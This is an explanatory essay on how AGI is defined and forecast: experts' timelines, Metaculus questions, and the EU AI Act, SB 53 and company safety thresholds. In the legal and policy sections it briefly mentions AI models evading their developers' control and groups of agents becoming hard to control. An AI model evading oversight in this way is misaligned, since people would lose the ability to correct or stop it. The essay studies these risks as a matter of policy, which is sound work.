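Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, now uses it for two levels. In the 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" could do everything human minds have ever done, including inventing new theories of physics. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expected full AGI three to six years after that.

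In September 2026, Legg still put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 50%, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview. He also said that GPT-6 Astra did not meet OpenAI's own definition of AGI. In November he raised his estimate to a provisional 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

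A much later date comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

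The median expert expected such a system in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047. Both groups were assuming that it arrives this century, which they considered 80% likely. The median expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we interpolate between these figures, their overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

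Panelists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could happen some time after a system met the conditions.

### Wording or people?

Legg and the panel differ in what they were forecasting and in how fast they expect AI to improve. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers shows the effect of wording more clearly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

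The 69-year gap is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers probably don't explain the gap. But the questions differed in more than one word. The second group first considered when machines would take over particular occupations, which may have made full automation seem further away.

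Differences in definition explain less of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's. In late 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years, which puts full AGI between about 2030 and 2034. The panel's definition requires excellent professional work but no new theories of physics, so Legg should expect AI to meet it no later than full AGI, unless high costs or a slow commercial release delayed it. Without such delays, his forecast is at least 16 years earlier than the median expert's, even on the same definition.

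These two findings are compatible, because the wording of a definition shifts forecasts more for people who expect slow progress. Suppose one definition requires 12 more units of ability than another. A forecaster who expects AI to gain three units a year will predict a four-year gap between meeting the two definitions, and one who expects half a unit a year will predict a 24-year gap.

Changing the group of forecasters had a smaller effect: the medians for experts and superforecasters were only three years apart. But forecasters within each group disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributed about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

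Recent results favour the people who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Murphy and colleagues' experts had also given AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. An OpenAI model produced a proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026. This record is only a weak reason to treat 2050 as too late, because underestimating progress in mathematics and on benchmarks over 18 months does not show how wrong someone is about every office job.

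### Metaculus and the single unified system

The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and both were still open in the second half of 2026. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one system to pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a version of Turing's imitation game;
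- score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns make sense only to a reader with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder tests, listed in a mirror of the question on another forecasting site. The system must pass a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and average 90% on a large set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject.

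A later version of the question, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026, requires only the 90% average on the exam questions and drops the earlier rule against weak subjects. A system that scored 50% in law and 95% in most other subjects could now pass.

Metaculus' median dates have moved in both directions.

| When people forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
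|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both dates moved later while AI was improving quickly, possibly because forecasters began to look at the remaining tests instead of at AI as a whole. In February 2026, Ethan Mollick said that only the Atari game was left on the weaker list, according to Blockchain News. The limit on SAT exams may be a greater obstacle. Companies train their models on much of the internet and rarely publish exactly what they used, so outsiders cannot check whether a model was trained on fewer than ten exams.

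Some forecasters may also be predicting when AI will match their own idea of AGI, without paying much attention to the tests. The tests are all short compared with a job, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to replace most office workers. This helps explain why Metaculus' dates are so much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though only Metaculus requires robotics.

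Both questions require a single "unified" system. In the harder one, for instance, the system should be able to explain its exam answers and report on its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs bundled together for the tests, but it is easy to get around. A chatbot could hand the building work to a separate robot program and describe what the robot was doing.

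The rule might also exclude the form that general AI takes. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) argues that AGI may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. If so, the question could remain unresolved even after such a society had taken over most office work. Requiring a unified system is reasonable for someone studying minds, but a collection of agents could be just as hard for people to control.

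The harder question can be settled by a direct demonstration, by a credible statement from developers that their system meets all the tests, or by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not be enough, because he did not claim that Astra could pass these tests.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

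Most of the ideas and evidence needed for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The system would have to combine these in a new way, which is close to what Chollet called extreme generalisation. Testers could also recognise success because they already know the answer.

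The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so a system might fail only because it had too little training data. A success would be suspect if the training data included later material, such as a modern introduction to an old book, or if the testers' questions hinted at the answer.

It also tests only one subject. A system built for theoretical physics might pass without being able to plan a holiday, while almost every human would fail. The test is therefore much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI, and it measures originality better than breadth. DeepMind's leaders also use more than one definition of AGI. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute in September with an essay that defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to *Google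 DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

### Settling a forecast of breadth, transfer or robustness

Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a specific skill is much easier to measure than generality, because a tester can build a test around it. A forecast of breadth needs an agreed list of tasks. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 "powerful AI" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The deadline is now close, and AI has produced mathematics of that standard. But to settle the forecast, someone would have to list the disciplines and decide how to compare a model with a prize-winning biologist. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction checkable and expressed doubt that it would come true.

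Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. A system first attempts a large set of tasks for which testers know how well people typically do, and it fails if it does worse than that on any of them. A team then spends a month or more looking for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may examine the system's internals to find one. If the team finds no such task, the system passes.

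The first stage needs to allow for chance failures, because a system with a 99.9% probability of passing each of 1,000 tasks would pass all of them only 37% of the time. In the second stage, one confirmed failure is enough to rule a system out, but a pass is less certain because it depends on how hard the team looked for failures. For example, KataGo seemed unbeatable until researchers trained a program to search for its weaknesses.

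*How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026) proposes a test closer to real work. A judge designs several days of tasks, which may include training, and a person or an AI does them on an ordinary computer. The test would measure learning on the job as well as existing skill, but two judges could choose very different jobs and reach different verdicts.

Forecasts of transfer depend on how the test is set up. Suppose someone had bet in March 2026 that a model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark with only one of ARC Prize's two harnesses, so the outcome would have depended on which harness counted, and few people would have thought to specify that. Such a forecast should also state what the model is allowed to have trained on, as the SAT rule on Metaculus does, and developers would have to let somebody check the training data.

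To measure robustness, a tester could write down 20 changes in conditions, keep the list sealed until the test, and publish the system's lowest score. Forecasters could then predict when that score would first reach 90%. A question about robustness to opponents would need to limit their budget. For example, forecasters could predict whether anyone spending less than $1 million can make the system fail more than half the time. Again, one successful attack would settle the question, but a lack of successful attacks might mean only that few people had tried.

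All three properties can therefore support a forecast that people can resolve unambiguously, if its author fixes the tasks, conditions and harness in advance. But people are then forecasting the result of one test, and a developer may train its models for that test.

### Forecasting particular dangers

A government planning for a pandemic needs to know when AI could help someone cause one. Suppose companies selling synthetic DNA need three years to introduce better checks on their customers, and forecasters give AI a 10% chance of enabling beginners to make a dangerous virus by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2035. A government that plans for the median date will start in 2032. One that will accept no more than a 10% risk has to start in 2026. Neither government needs to know when AGI will arrive, and the early, unlikely dates matter more than the median.

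Forecasts of specific abilities also show sooner whether the forecasters are any good, whereas a forecast for 2050 would take decades to check. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could manage 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, which runs the test, added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel had expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

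Forecasters have begun to do the same for AI research, the ability behind I. J. Good's chain of self-improving machines. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up if models achieved certain hypothetical results. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is more precise than AGI, though only the company would really know when it had reached that point.

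Specific forecasts have two weaknesses. First, the ability they measure may be a poor stand-in for the dangerous one. Chatbots, for example, beat experts on written questions about virology but did not make beginners competent in a laboratory. Second, forecasters can only ask about dangers someone has thought of, and even some of those, such as a gradual loss of control in which many organisations come to depend on AI, have no obvious test.

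Asking about AI's overall effect on society avoids the second weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average probability of 24% that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together these make 35%, while the panel's median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but many of these experts seem to think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

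Forecasts of the catastrophe itself are less useful. On Metaculus, the median forecast from 168 people was a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Their answers depend on what each of them meant by AGI, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers need a definition even if forecasters cannot agree on one. The EU's AI Act applies special rules to a "general-purpose AI model", defined as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. This definition is based on breadth and does not compare the model with people.

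The phrase alone is too vague for a company to apply, so the European Commission adopted a working rule in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines treat models built only to play chess, transcribe speech or predict the weather as too narrow, even if their training took ten times that many operations.

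The Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, though the developer can contest this.

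A model that can help a beginner make a dangerous virus may be far behind the best models in two years, but the virus would be just as dangerous. If the group is defined by comparison with the best models of the day, such a model could drop out of it. The computing threshold keeps some of these models in the group, because the amount of computing used to train them does not change.

The Commission can also add a general-purpose model to the group after considering criteria in an annex to the Act. These include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The criteria therefore cover breadth and transfer, as well as autonomy and tool access, which are two of the properties that matter most for loss of control.

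A different part of the Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them robust. These include many narrow systems in sensitive uses, such as software that keeps an electricity grid or water supply safe. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. The Act treats robustness as something a dangerous system should have, whereas a definition of AGI that requires robustness would exclude brittle systems.

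Biological design tools are the clearest gap. Training ESM3, a 2024 protein design model, took about 10²⁴ operations. That is more than the Commission's minimum, but the model does not fit the working rule because it generates proteins. The annex lets the Commission consider biological sequences as a type of output, but only for models that already count as general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research and systems used only for military purposes.

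### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk directly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a "frontier model" will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
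- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty deaths is far below mass death or lasting loss of human control, so the law covers many events that most researchers would not call catastrophic. But it leaves out some accidents. The missile strike in Minab killed more than 150 people, and even if a frontier model had given mistaken advice about the target, that would not fit any of the three descriptions.

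None of the three requires a model to be general, since the law defines the danger by what a model does. But the law regulates only frontier models, which must be trained on a broad set of data, be designed for "generality of output", be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. A protein model like ESM3 used about a hundredth of that much computing, and it would probably not count as general either.

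| System | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A leading chatbot | Covered, with systemic risk | Covered |
| A protein design model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Probably outside | Outside |
| A program that only plays Go | Outside | Outside |
| Software that controls a power grid | Outside, but the high-risk rules will apply | Outside |
| A very large model built only for AI research | Unclear | Unclear |
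| Many small agents that work as a group | Depends on each model | Outside, if every model is below the threshold |

The last two rows matter most for loss of control. A model that could only do AI research might satisfy the Commission's working rule by producing text and code, but its developer could argue that it lacked significant generality. In a group of agents, each model might be too small for the strictest rules to apply, even if the group was more capable than any single large model.

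Computing thresholds have a related weakness, because they measure the computation used to train a model. A better harness can greatly improve a model's performance without further training, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but it would not move the model across any legal threshold. However, a developer can calculate whether a model will cross a threshold before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, which should help as training methods change.

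Lawmakers can write a threshold for specialised models too. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Company thresholds for dangerous abilities

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks depend much less on the idea of generality. The companies name particular abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds in each of three areas.

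| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat with laboratory equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
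| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The lower biology threshold mainly concerns beginners and the higher one experts. Anthropic likewise has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers the same three areas and adds harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

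Most of these thresholds describe what people could do with a model that they could not do without it, which is what Hong and colleagues measured in their laboratory trial. Such thresholds would work just as well for a specialised tool. But each company applies its framework only to its own models, and a university group that releases a protein design model has usually made no similar commitment.

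SB 53 gives the promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time they violate it. But they choose their own thresholds, can rewrite them, and do most of the testing. Even a specific threshold can be disputed. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one for automated AI research.
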